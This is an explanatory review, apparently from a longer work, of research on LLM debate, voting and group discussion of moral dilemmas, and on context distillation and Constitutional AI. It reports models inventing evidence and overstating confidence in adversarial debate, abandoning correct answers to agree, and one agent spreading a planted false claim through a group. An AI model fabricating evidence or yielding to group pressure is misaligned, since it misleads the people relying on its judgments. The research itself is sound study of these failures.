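"Debate" is also the name of a different, older method, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a human or a weaker model then picks one. Unlike the agents in a discussion, who may change their answers, these debaters have to defend the side they were given. The method assumes that it is easier to argue for the truth than for a lie.

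Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, but the judge could not. After a debate, human judges picked the right one of two answers 88% of the time, compared with 60% with no help and 78% when a single model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Model judges were right 76%, 48% and 54% of the time, respectively. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

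Later results are less consistent. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90% in one setting and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although the drop may be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that on code and logic tasks a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of trusting them. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique is probably enough.

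The judges in Khan and colleagues' study benefited from debate because the debaters had information the judges lacked. A judge of the tea quarrel has read the same post as the debaters, so debate helps only when they point out something the judge missed. If both verdicts are reasonable, the result may depend mostly on which debater argues better.

### Five agents on seven benchmarks

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) is the best-known comparison of discussion with voting. It used five agents, all copies of one small model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B. The seven benchmarks covered simple arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense, choosing how a passage continues, and human preferences between AI replies. In decentralized discussion, every agent read every answer. In sparse discussion, each agent read only some of the answers, and in centralized discussion,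 a single agent merged them all.

Voting had the highest average accuracy for both models. Qwen averaged 72% with single answers, 77% with a vote, and 74% with the best form of discussion. Llama averaged 62%, 72% and 70%. Discussion often beat a single answer, but a plain vote usually did at least as well as discussion.

The two benchmarks that matter most here gave very different results:

| | Arithmetic, Qwen | Arithmetic, Llama | Preferences, Qwen | Preferences, Llama |
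|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Vote without discussion | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Five rounds, decentralized | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Five rounds, sparse | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Voting works very well on arithmetic because wrong answers rarely match. Discussion removed much of this advantage, and after five decentralized rounds Qwen's vote was less accurate than a single answer.

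### Why discussion leaves the average unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple mathematical model. Each agent has a weight $\alpha^{(k)}$ for every possible answer $k$ and gives each answer with probability proportional to its weight. After a round, it adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, itself included:

$$\alpha_t^{(k)} = \alpha_{t-1}^{(k)} + c_t^{(k)}$$

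Here $c_t^{(k)}$ is the number of agents that gave answer $k$ in the previous round.

Suppose there are two possible answers, and all five agents start with a weight of 3 on the right one and 2 on the wrong one. Each then answers correctly with probability 3/5, or 60%. If four of the five are right, the new weights are 7 and 3, and each agent's belief in the right answer rises to 70%. If only two are right, the weights are 5 and 5, and that belief falls to 50%.

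| Agents that were right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1% | 8% | 23% | 35% | 26% | 8% |
| New belief in the right answer | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |

The gains and losses cancel exactly. On average three agents are right, so the expected new belief is $(3+3)/(5+5)$, which is still 60%. In general, if the weights add up to $A$, the belief in the right answer is $p$ and there are $N$ agents, the right answer starts with weight $pA$ and gains $Np$ votes on average:

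$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{new}}] = \frac{pA + Np}{A + N} = p$$

Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale. Another example is a gambler's money in a series of fair bets. It goes up and down, but its expected value never changes.

Discussion can still make the final vote less accurate. In the example, a vote of five agents before any discussion is right 68.3% of the time. After one round, all five have the same belief, which has shifted up or down by chance. A vote on their new answers is right only 66.7% of the time, because some of the errors that used to be independent are now shared.

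The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds when identical agents all read one another, but it can fail when each agent reads only its neighbors. If the agents start with different beliefs, the expected value of the group's combined belief still stays constant as long as all the agents read one another and each belief has the same total weight.

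Choi and colleagues checked the prediction by tracking the average accuracy of individual answers over five rounds, and on most benchmarks it barely changed. But their figures start at round 1, after the agents had read one another's answers. By then Qwen's accuracy on arithmetic was 54%, compared with 81% for a single answer. On formal logic it kept falling, from 49% to 40%. These declines, which the theorem doesn't predict, show that real discussions can lower accuracy.

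### The one benchmark about values

The preference benchmark, HH-RLHF, consists of pairs of AI replies, each pair labeled with the reply that people preferred. Choi and colleagues showed each model 300 pairs in random order and asked which reply was "relatively more helpful and/or harmless". Guessing would score 0.50 on average, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/300}$, or about 0.03, so it would usually score between 0.44 and 0.56.

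Every score in the table falls within that range, so Llama's apparently large gain from discussion, from 0.44 to 0.54, could be the difference between two chance results. GPT-4 did slightly better, scoring 0.56 with a vote of three agents and 0.55 after three rounds of discussion.

These results provide very little evidence about whether discussion improves value judgments. If a model's answers are close to coin flips, it has no tendency toward the correct answer for a vote to strengthen. The wording of the question may be part of the reason, since one reply can be more helpful but less harmless than the other, and the prompt doesn't explain how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. Stronger models can do better on such pairs, as the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested did on safety preferences. A useful comparison would use models like those, or the moral dilemmas that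 other researchers have had models discuss.

### Counting votes and weighing arguments

The main objection to the martingale result is that its agents only count answers. If one agent writes "no one is at fault" and another explains in detail why the girlfriend is now afraid to confide in her partner, each adds one vote. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, point out that the result leaves out any thinking an agent does about what it reads. Hu and colleagues proved in 2025 that discussion can beat a majority vote under other assumptions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents their result alongside Choi and colleagues' theorem.

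*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the counting model by giving arguments weight. Suppose the five agents from the example split three to two in favor of the right answer, which makes the weights 6 and 4. If their arguments are worth two extra votes and both go to the right answer, the weights become 8 and 4, and belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 67%. If each side's arguments are worth one extra vote, the weights become 7 and 5, and that belief falls to 58%. Arguments help only when the right answer's share of the argument weight is larger than the current belief in it.

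Zhao and colleagues tested whether models respond to the content of an argument. They took correct and incorrect explanations from earlier discussions, removed every mention of the answer, matched them in length, and showed them to two small models on science and general exam questions. In all four combinations of model and benchmark, the model favored the right answer more after seeing the correct explanation than after seeing the incorrect one. This is good evidence that agents do more than count votes, at least on questions with known answers.

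The evidence is less encouraging for moral questions. In *MoReBench*, models could usually be persuaded to choose either action by experts' arguments for it, so a discussion between such models may favor whichever side gives the more detailed argument.

### When discussion helps

Zhao and colleagues divide the effect of discussion into three parts. It can recover a right answer that lost the first vote, reach a right answer that no agent gave at first, or overturn a right answer that won the vote. In one test, four slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B answered 300 exam questions, and their first vote was right on 217. Discussion recovered the right answer on 16 questions, reached a new right answer on 2 and overturned a right answer on 6, for a net gain of 12. So discussion seems only rarely to produce a right answer that no agent started with.

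With a similar computing budget, discussion among ordinary copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% over eight sets of questions, compared with 71.6% for a vote over 20 samples. Most of that lead came from 60 moral exam questions, on which discussion scored 50% and voting 30%. Without those questions, the lead shrinks to 0.8 points. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the discussion on them with five random seeds, it scored 68%, so a single run is unreliable.

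Models have more to discuss when their first answers differ. Zhu and colleagues drew ten answers and started the discussion from the five most varied. They also trained the agents to state their confidence from 0 to 10 and to take the others' confidence into account. On formal logic, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55% with a plain vote, 57% with ordinary discussion and 62% with both changes. Zhu and colleagues also prove that expected belief in the right answer rises if confident answers are right more often than unconfident ones. But the training rewarded agents for being right, which requires an answer key, and a moral dilemma with two possible verdicts allows little variety.

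*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) also needs an answer key. It trained a small classifier to decide from the record of a discussion when to overturn the majority, and 81% of the classifier's reversals were correct. Choi and colleagues tried a fix that needs no answer key, in which each agent adopted the previous round's majority answer 30% of the time. This raised average accuracy after five decentralized rounds from 71% to 76%, still below the 77% of a plain vote.

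### How discussion fails

Agents often give up right answers to agree with each other. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. After two rounds of discussion, the vote on common-sense questions was less accurate in all ten groups, and in one group accuracy fell from 58% to 50%. On school mathematics, six groups improved and four got worse, perhaps because calculation mistakes are easier to point out.

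Telling models to win a debate causes different problems from telling them to agree. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, asked pairs of models to find errors in AI-written answers. Models that had to defend opposite sides invented evidence and overstated their confidence. Models that sought consensus repeated each other's points, and the stronger one often abandoned a correct judgment. Models did better than in either of these setups when they were told to add missing evidence, accept each other's correct points and look for weaknesses in their own claims, while a program checked their quotations. A similar approach would suit moral dilemmas, where a model can check what the post says even if nobody can check the verdict.

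A developer who trains on the results should also save the answers from before the discussion. In Zhao and colleagues' groups, all four agents agreed on 66% of questions at first and 96% after five rounds, while the accuracy of the vote rose only from 76% to 78%. The share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly fell from 84% to 79%. Unanimity after a discussion is therefore weak evidence that a verdict is right, and training a student only on the final answers would leave out the agents' earlier disagreement.

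## How discussion changes moral verdicts

In experiments on moral questions, discussion has shifted models' verdicts in particular directions. The direction depends on which models take part, which one answers first and what information each one has. These shifts differ from the martingale result, in which discussion among agents that only count votes leaves their average belief unchanged.

### The model that will not move

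In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen had pairs of language models discuss posts from r/AmItheAsshole. From 3,272 posts, they kept the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both models in a pair answered at the same time, choosing one of five verdicts: the author is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the post leaves out too much to tell. If their verdicts differed, the discussion continued for up to four rounds. The instructions prioritized finding the correct verdict and warned against switching just to agree.

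| Pair | Agreed at once | Never agreed | First model changed its verdict | Second model changed its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude | 66% | 9% | 3.1% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 54% | 17% | 0.6% | 41.2% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53% | 12% | 34.1% | 33.3% |

These are shares of all 1,000 dilemmas, including those that needed no discussion. GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed at first on 464 dilemmas. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on 6 of them and Gemini on 412.

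A simple calculation shows why the more stubborn model usually decides the result. Suppose two models hold different verdicts and keep talking until they agree. In each round, the first switches to the other's verdict with probability $a$, and the second does so with probability $b$. Let $w$ be the chance that they settle on the first model's original verdict. If only the second model switches, they have settled on it. If neither switches, the chance is still $w$. If both switch, they have swapped verdicts, and the chance becomes $1-w$. So

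$$w = (1-a)b + (1-a)(1-b)\,w + ab\,(1-w), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad w = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

If the first model switches 5% of the time and the second 50%, they settle on the first model's verdict 91% of the time. The formula does not depend on which model is right. If the first model is right in 40% of their disagreements and the second in the other 60%, discussion ends with the right verdict only 42% of the time, which is worse than choosing between the two verdicts at random. Discussion helps only if models switch more often when they are wrong. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had no answer key, so they could not check whether the models did this.

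GPT-4.1 also had the most one-sided verdicts. In the first round it put all the blame on the other party in 79% to 85% of dilemmas, compared with about 55% for Claude and 51% for Gemini. When another model discussed the dilemmas with GPT-4.1, the pair's final verdicts were distributed much like GPT-4.1's own. A student model trained on those verdicts would mostly tell people that the other person was at fault, on posts that had divided human readers and gave only the author's side.

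This is hard to call an improvement. The posts were chosen because forum members disagreed about them, so agreement with the forum is a poor standard. If the standard is instead the spread of human verdicts, two models that disagree about a divisive post match it better than two that reach agreement through discussion.

The models' reasons changed along with their verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model label up to five values in each explanation, such as personal autonomy or empathy, and measured how much the two models' values overlapped on a scale from 0 to 1. In discussions that began with disagreement and ended in agreement, the overlap rose from 0.35 to 0.45 between Claude and GPT-4.1, and from 0.27 to 0.42 between GPT-4.1 and Gemini. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT-4.1's appeals to personal liberty. The labels are rough, since a human's labels overlapped with the model's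 by only 0.53. Still, a developer who reads only the last round may see two explanations that support the same verdict with similar values, and no sign that one model changed its verdict to match the other's.

### Who answers first

GPT-4.1's resistance to changing its verdict disappeared when the models took turns. When Claude answered first and GPT-4.1 read Claude's verdict before replying, they agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time. When GPT-4.1 answered first, first-round agreement was only 40%, lower than when neither model could see the other's answer.

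Sachdeva and van Nuenen summarized the behavior of each model with a statistical model of the log-odds that model $m$ gives verdict $v$:

$$\text{preference for } v + \alpha_m\,[v \text{ was its last verdict}] + \gamma_m^{\text{prev}}\, n^{\text{prev}} + \gamma_m^{\text{within}}\, n^{\text{within}}$$

Here $n^{\text{prev}}$ counts how often $v$ came up in earlier rounds, and $n^{\text{within}}$ counts how many models have already given it in the current round. Raising $e$ to the power of each coefficient gives the number by which that factor multiplies the odds of the verdict.

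| | Its own last verdict | A verdict from an earlier round | A verdict given just before, in the same round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3 | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.2 |

When GPT-4.1 is evenly torn between two verdicts and has not yet answered, about 90% of the time it chooses the one another model has just given. Once it has given its own verdict, it tends to keep it. So GPT-4.1 seems to stick more to whichever verdict comes first in the conversation than to its own moral view. The exact figures depend on what else the statistical model includes, but the differences between the language models mostly remain.

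With three participants, the models agreed on virtually every dilemma, but the verdict they agreed on could still depend on the speaking order. When GPT-4.1 went first and Claude last, over 70% of dilemmas ended with all the blame on the other party. This effect disappeared when Claude went second. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, kept its own verdicts about as firmly as GPT-4.1 did, but reading another model's verdict in the same round roughly halved its odds of choosing that verdict.

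Telling a model that it will take part in a discussion may change its verdict before the discussion begins. When Gemini judged the posts alone, it blamed only the other party about 27% of the time and both sides about 25% of the time. In the first round of simultaneous debate, before it had read any other answer, those figures were about 51% and 7%. Its first-round verdict matched its solo verdict on 54% of dilemmas, while GPT-4.1's matched on about 86%. The two prompts also differed in other wording, so the cause is uncertain. To see what discussion changed, a developer should therefore compare the final verdicts with ordinary solo answers as well as with the first round.

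Different instructions changed how often models revised their verdicts, but not which models revised most. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave agreement the same weight as correctness, all three models revised more, and GPT-4.1 still revised least. When they told the models to win the argument, the share of discussions without agreement rose from 9–17% to 15–24%.

The study ran each discussion only once, and newer models that reason before answering may behave differently. Even so, a developer can guard against order effects with little extra computation by having the models answer in several different orders and treating any verdict that changes with the order as unsettled. If the same model always answers first, the student may learn only that model's verdicts.

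### Accepting harm for the greater good

The Marginal Revolution blog post *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021) lists the main findings of a study by Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami. After discussion, groups of people gave more utilitarian verdicts on some dilemmas than individuals did. But the discussion did not change what members thought in private. They went along with a group verdict they did not necessarily agree with.

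Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, looked for the same shift in six models: GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. Each model first rated on its own how acceptable an act was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Two or three copies of the model, told to reach a consensus, then discussed the act for six rounds, after which each copy rated it privately. In *personal* dilemmas, someone harms a person directly to help many others, for example when a doctor poisons a patient who plans to infect people with a deadly disease. In *impersonal* dilemmas, the harm is less direct, for example when the doctor presses a hospital override that ends the patient's life.

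On personal dilemmas, which involve direct harm, groups rated the harm as more acceptable than solo models did, and pairs and triads did not differ significantly from each other. Ratings on impersonal dilemmas did not change significantly. In the statistical model, being in a group multiplies the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by $e^{\beta}$. For personal dilemmas $\beta$ was 0.594, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. If a solo model had a 30% chance of rating an act 5 or higher, a group member's chance would be about 44%.

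All six models shifted, but by different amounts. The factor was about 5.2 for Gemma 3, 3.4 for Qwen3, and between 1.8 and 2.2 for the other four. GPT-4.1 shifted significantly only in groups of three or more.

One of the published discussions shows how a rating can rise. In wartime, a doctor who performs fatal experiments tells a parent to hand over one of two children, or he will take both. Two copies of a model discussed whether choosing a child would be acceptable, and their successive ratings were 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5. By the second turn they had already mentioned coercion, the chance to save one child and the trauma that would follow. The main idea they added later was that choosing could show "moral resilience". Each copy praised the other's last message, and neither argued for a lower rating. In this one example, the ratings seem to have risen more because the copies kept encouraging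 each other than because of a new argument.

#### Different reasons in people and models

A person who refuses to push a stranger off a bridge may be following a rule against killing, or may just be reluctant to act. To separate these motives, researchers also use dilemmas in which acting produces the worse outcome and dilemmas in which no rule forbids acting. They then estimate sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and a general preference for doing nothing. Rokosz and colleagues used this method to compare individuals with groups of people in *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* (2025). Groups were more sensitive to consequences, but no less sensitive to norms and no more willing to act. The shift in people's verdicts therefore seems to come from paying more attention to outcomes rather than from caring less about rules.

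The explanation for the shift differed between models. Keshmirian and colleagues report that some models became less sensitive to norms in groups, while others became more impartial between people or more inclined to act. These explanations are less certain than the shift itself. In the paper's first version, Llama 3.3 groups also became more favorable to some choices with worse outcomes, but the later conference poster describes a consistent preference for the greater good.

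Whether the shift is an improvement depends on the standard used to judge it. A utilitarian would welcome it, at least where the harm does save more people. It could also make a model's judgments more uniform, if the model initially judged hands-on harm more harshly than indirect harm, as people tend to. But the groups would do worse than the solo models under a written specification that rules out directly harming a patient. If human judgment is the standard, the developer has to decide whether to ask people alone or in groups.

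The shift would also affect a student more strongly than it affects human group members. People kept their private judgments after the discussion. A model likewise returns to its usual answers in a new conversation, because the discussion is no longer in its context. But a student trained on the group's ratings will learn to accept more direct harm even when it answers alone.

The composition of the group can strengthen or reverse the shift. In later experiments, Keshmirian and colleagues found that pairing different models lowered the odds of a higher, more utilitarian rating by about 26%, whereas pairing identical models raised them by 30%. Pairing models of different sizes multiplied the odds by about 4, so mixing models does not reliably cancel the shift.

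### Facts that drop out of the conversation

Discussion should help most when each participant knows something the others don't. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents keep such facts in the discussion. They used 710 Reddit disputes that had divided human readers and 1,044 news articles on controversial issues. For each, GPT-5 listed the separate facts and marked as critical those whose omission could change the judgment. A typical dispute had about 12 facts, 8 of them critical.

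Each agent received only some of the facts and a starting stance, such as "yes, the author is wrong". It wrote an opening post and then revised its view over three rounds. Depending on the discussion, each agent read either every other agent's answers or only those of its neighbors in a chain or a tree. Agents were told to keep the facts they knew as far as possible. After each round, GPT-5 checked which facts the answers still contained.

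The opening posts together contained nearly every fact. After three rounds, 22% to 72% of the critical facts no longer appeared in any agent's answer. GPT-4.1 lost the most, 54% to 65% on the disputes and around 70% on the news. Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 lost 22% to 23% on the disputes and 28% to 38% on the news. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 also wrote much shorter summaries than the other two, which may partly explain why it lost more facts.

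Agents lose some facts simply by rewriting their answers. When GPT-4.1 revised its own posts about the news without reading anyone else's, it lost 19% of the critical facts in three rounds, compared with 68% in a full discussion. So reading and replying to other agents probably caused most of the loss. Having to fit both facts and replies into one paragraph may have added to it.

Wan and colleagues also report that individual agents lost 61% to 85% of their own critical facts, but this figure is harder to interpret. The score divides the facts an agent kept by all the facts in either its original set or its new answer. An agent that keeps all four of its original facts and learns four more would score only 50%. The loss across the whole group doesn't have this problem.

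Some facts lost in discussion matter little. In one dispute, a woman has reminded her boyfriend several times to renew his passport before a trip that cost them about $1,000 each. She plans to say nothing more and to travel alone if he misses the deadline. One agent first judged her wrong, but later decided that her choice wasn't wrong, although one last warning would be better. Its final paragraph no longer mentioned the passport, but the verdict was still sensible and the paragraph described the main conflict, between supporting a partner and setting limits.

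But the loss often seems more serious. GPT-5 judged that the facts remaining after three rounds would give a significantly misleading picture of 65% of the disputes and 58% of the news stories. The remaining facts were also more abstract than the lost ones. In the quarrel about tea, a discussion might keep "he was worried about her health" but lose the detail that he kept pushing after she had chosen.

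#### Whether the verdicts get worse

Wan and colleagues compared each group's majority verdict with the same model's answer when asked directly with the full background. The two matched in 59% to 76% of cases. They take this as a sign that discussion pulls agents back toward the model's prior view. That may be right, but with only two possible answers, some matches are due to chance. A group that weighed the facts well would also often agree with a model that had read them all. As with longer thinking, most of the training verdicts would be ones the generator already gives when asked directly.

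They also measured errors directly, on disputes where human readers had nearly all agreed and a single model with the full story had judged correctly. The group's majority was wrong in 19.2% of these cases. This is the clearest evidence that discussion does harm, but the comparison puts discussion at a disadvantage. No agent saw the full story, and the researchers had assigned some agents the wrong stance at the start. The test also left out every case the single model had got wrong, so the group could match the single model but not beat it. If all the agents had read the full story, they might have made far fewer mistakes.

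Mixing model families seemed to slow the loss of critical facts. On the news set, a group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60% of them, compared with 36% for a group of three GPT versions. But when each model talked only to copies of itself in fully connected discussions, Gemini 3 kept 65%, Qwen 3.5 kept 72% and GPT-4.1 kept 32%, which averages 56%. So most of the benefit may come from including models that retain more facts, rather than from mixing families.

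A shrinking set of facts also makes it easier for one bad participant to mislead the rest. Wan and colleagues gave one agent a false claim about a news story and a stance opposite to the other agents'. The false claim appeared in 59% of the groups' final outputs, although GPT-4.1 identified every such claim as false when given the full article.

Training on the last round would pass this problem on to the student, which sees the full original post but learns to write an answer that uses only some of its facts. The student may learn to overlook details that an ordinary answer from the generator would have mentioned. Its answers could then be less complete than the generator's, even if its verdicts are more consistent.

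### Assigning perspectives and keeping dissent

Giving each agent a different point of view to defend can keep them from converging. Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, did this for a case in which a hospital system has 32 ventilators for 58 patients. Six copies of OpenAI's o3 played characters, each with its own principles, typical questions and arguments to avoid. They made opening statements, replied to one another and voted by secret ballot on four policies. Zohny used two panels, both of which included a disability-rights advocate, an intensive-care nurse, a virtue ethicist and a consequentialist. The first also had a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist, while the second had a deontologist and a legal adviser instead.

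Both panels chose the same policy, which ranks patients by their chance of survival and settles ties with a lottery that favors health workers and people from deprived areas. However, they reached it by different arguments. The second panel paid more attention to legal risk, public trust and the distress of staff who have to act against their conscience, and the four characters who sat on both panels changed their final positions. Zohny ran each panel once, on a single case, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Still, the final vote is a poor summary of the discussion, because a student model trained only on the chosen policy would not learn how the panels' reasons differed.

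The choice of perspectives can also change the verdict. Keshmirian and colleagues told some agents to reason from duties and others as utilitarians. Two duty-based agents moved toward utilitarian verdicts as they talked, perhaps partly because they had started near one end of the scale. A duty-based agent and a utilitarian one moved away from utilitarian verdicts. Keshmirian and colleagues present mixed perspectives as a way to undo the shift toward accepting harm. This may well work, but a developer who picks the panel is partly picking the verdict. The developer should therefore justify that choice by a stated standard, such as a specification or the range of views among the people the model will advise.

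When Wan and colleagues told agents to give strong priority to their original view, the group kept a much wider spread of stances, while the number of facts that survived the discussion hardly changed. The researchers suggest keeping a shared record of the evidence, tracking caveats explicitly and checking both before the group settles on an answer, but they did not test these measures.

A developer could keep such a record and also assign perspectives to the agents. For the tea quarrel, the record would include the man's persistence and its effect on his girlfriend's trust. One agent could argue from her right to choose and another from his concern for her health. The model that writes the training answer would receive the original post, the record, every agent's first verdict and the strongest objection to the majority, instead of only the last round. Experts could compare its answers with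 ones based on the last round alone, without knowing which is which.

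## Training prompted principles into the weights

A page of principles in the prompt can change a model's verdict on the tea quarrel, but the model has to process that page again in every conversation. Such texts can also be much longer than a page. In *Claude's new constitution*, Willison (2026) puts the length of Anthropic's constitution at over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times that of the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5. Context distillation removes the need to process the text each time by training the model to answer without it the way it did with the text in its prompt.

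### The prompted model as teacher

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced the method. Their text was a 4,600-word prompt made up of 14 invented conversations, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. The model with this prompt is the teacher, and a copy of the same model without it is the student. Training minimizes

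$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the prompt and $X$ is text from a large general collection. The original model, with the prompt in front of it, gives the text probability $p_0(X \mid C)$. The student gives it probability $p_\theta(X)$ without the prompt. Only the student's weights, $\theta$, change during training. The symbol $D_{KL}$ stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

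$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the generator finds the man with the tea slightly at fault in 70% of its answers with the page of principles and in 20% without it. If the only other verdict is that no one is at fault, the divergence starts at about 0.58. It reaches zero when the student, without the page, finds him slightly at fault 70% of the time. Training on a majority vote would push the student's 70% to 100%.

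Training the model on the page itself would teach it to predict pages of principles rather than to follow the principles. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on the list learns that texts look like lists of numbers, so it does not start at 64.

The distilled models behaved much like the prompted ones. Both produced less toxic text than the original model, and at larger sizes they did about equally well. In direct comparisons, people preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation works slightly less well than prompting. The prompt also improved the models' harmlessness scores, even though none of its 14 conversations includes a refusal to help with something harmful.

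### Distilling instructions and reasoning

*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) extended the method to intermediate reasoning. The teacher receives a question with detailed instructions, writes out its reasoning and then answers. A program removes the reasoning. The student, which starts as a copy of the teacher, learns to give the final answer from the question alone or from a much shorter prompt.

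On ten language tasks, the model scored 43.4 with instructions and 9.0 without them, on a measure of overlap with reference answers. After distillation, it scored 34.7 without instructions and needed about one-eleventh as many tokens. Snell and colleagues also distilled step-by-step addition of eight-digit numbers, so the student could write the sum directly. This skill carried over to other questions that involved addition.

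A student can also learn to respond to the wrong cue. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues numbered four tasks and trained a student to do the task whose number it was given. When each task always came with its own kind of text, the student mostly ignored the numbers. It was 68% accurate with the right number, and it still did the text's usual task with 61% accuracy when given a different number. After the researchers mixed the kinds of text across tasks, those figures were 70% and 16%.

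*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin et al., 2026) defines successful distillation over many different questions about a text, because training on a single question risks overfitting. A developer who distills a principle about respecting choices using only quarrels about food and drink runs the same risk.

### The ceiling on what distillation can add

If training reduces the loss to zero, the student gives every answer exactly as often as the prompted model did. Let $J$ be the average quality of a model's answers by the chosen standard. Then

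$$J_{\text{student}} - J_{\text{unprompted}} = \big(J_{\text{prompted}} - J_{\text{unprompted}}\big) - \big(J_{\text{prompted}} - J_{\text{student}}\big)$$

The first bracket is the gain from the text, which depends on what its writers put into it and how well the model applies it. The second bracket is the loss in distillation. In the ten-task experiment, the instructions added 34.4 points and distillation lost 8.7 of them, so the student gained 25.7.

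Exact distillation therefore gives the student no better judgment than the prompted model has. If the model misreads the principle about adults' choices and excuses anyone who means well, the student will do the same, and it can no longer correct the mistake by rereading the page. Before any training, the developer can compare the model's answers with and without the page to see how much there is to gain.

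A student can outperform its teacher when training combines several texts, since, as Snell and colleagues point out, each teacher may have had only some of them in its prompt. Combining texts this way could help when a specification is too long for the model to read at once. Imperfect copying can also remove some random error, as when a chess model learns from many weak players.

### Drafting, criticizing and rewriting

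A model can apply a text more thoroughly if it works in stages. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, did this to make Anthropic's models less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would assist with almost anything. The supervised stage runs as follows:

1. The model receives a request designed to provoke a harmful answer, such as one for help with hacking into a neighbor's wifi. It drafts a reply that recommends an app for the purpose.
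2. The prompt now asks for a critique of the draft against a principle, for example by pointing out anything unethical or illegal. The model writes that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbor's privacy and might break the law.
3. The model rewrites the reply to remove the problem. The new version advises against the hacking and mentions the legal risk.
4. It repeats the critique and revision, each time with a principle drawn at random from a set of 16.
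5. The developers pair the original request with the revised replies and fine-tune a pretrained model on them. They mix in ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.

Bai and colleagues had the model draft a response to each of 182,831 requests, then critique and revise it four times. The model therefore wrote nine pieces of text per request instead of one. The amplification consists of this extra work and the written principles.

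Separate models trained on human preferences scored the results. Each revision was more harmless on average than the one before, but also less helpful. Using more principles did not make the replies more harmless, though Bai and colleagues say it made them more varied.

The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet its revisions were still generally less harmful than its drafts. Large models did almost as well when asked directly for a revision, without a critique. The gain seems to have come more from the instruction to rewrite the reply than from careful reasoning about what was wrong with it. That instruction may be enough for wifi hacking, where the problem is obvious. In the tea quarrel, it is harder to see what the draft missed, so an inaccurate critique could do more damage.

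The student is trained only on the request and the revised reply, without the rejected draft, the critique or the principle that prompted the change. A revised answer about the tea therefore doesn't by itself determine which principle the student learns. Leaving out the critiques does protect the student from mistakes in them. Developers who want to keep the link between principle and verdict can instead train on reasoning that cites the specification.

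People who compared the models found the student more harmless than the helpful-only model, but less harmless than one trained on human feedback about harm. A later stage of reinforcement learning closed that gap. Bai and colleagues saw little benefit in adding context distillation, because reinforcement learning improved the models much more. The method may also work less well for small models. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that small models can collapse when trained on the extra synthetic data, as Llama 3 8B did.

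### Learning from the student's own answers

In the methods above, the student trains on text it did not write, either from a general collection or from another model. Once in use, it has to continue its own text, a mismatch researchers call exposure bias. If it begins a reply with "Your girlfriend overreacted", which the prompted teacher would hardly ever write, it has had no training in how to recover.

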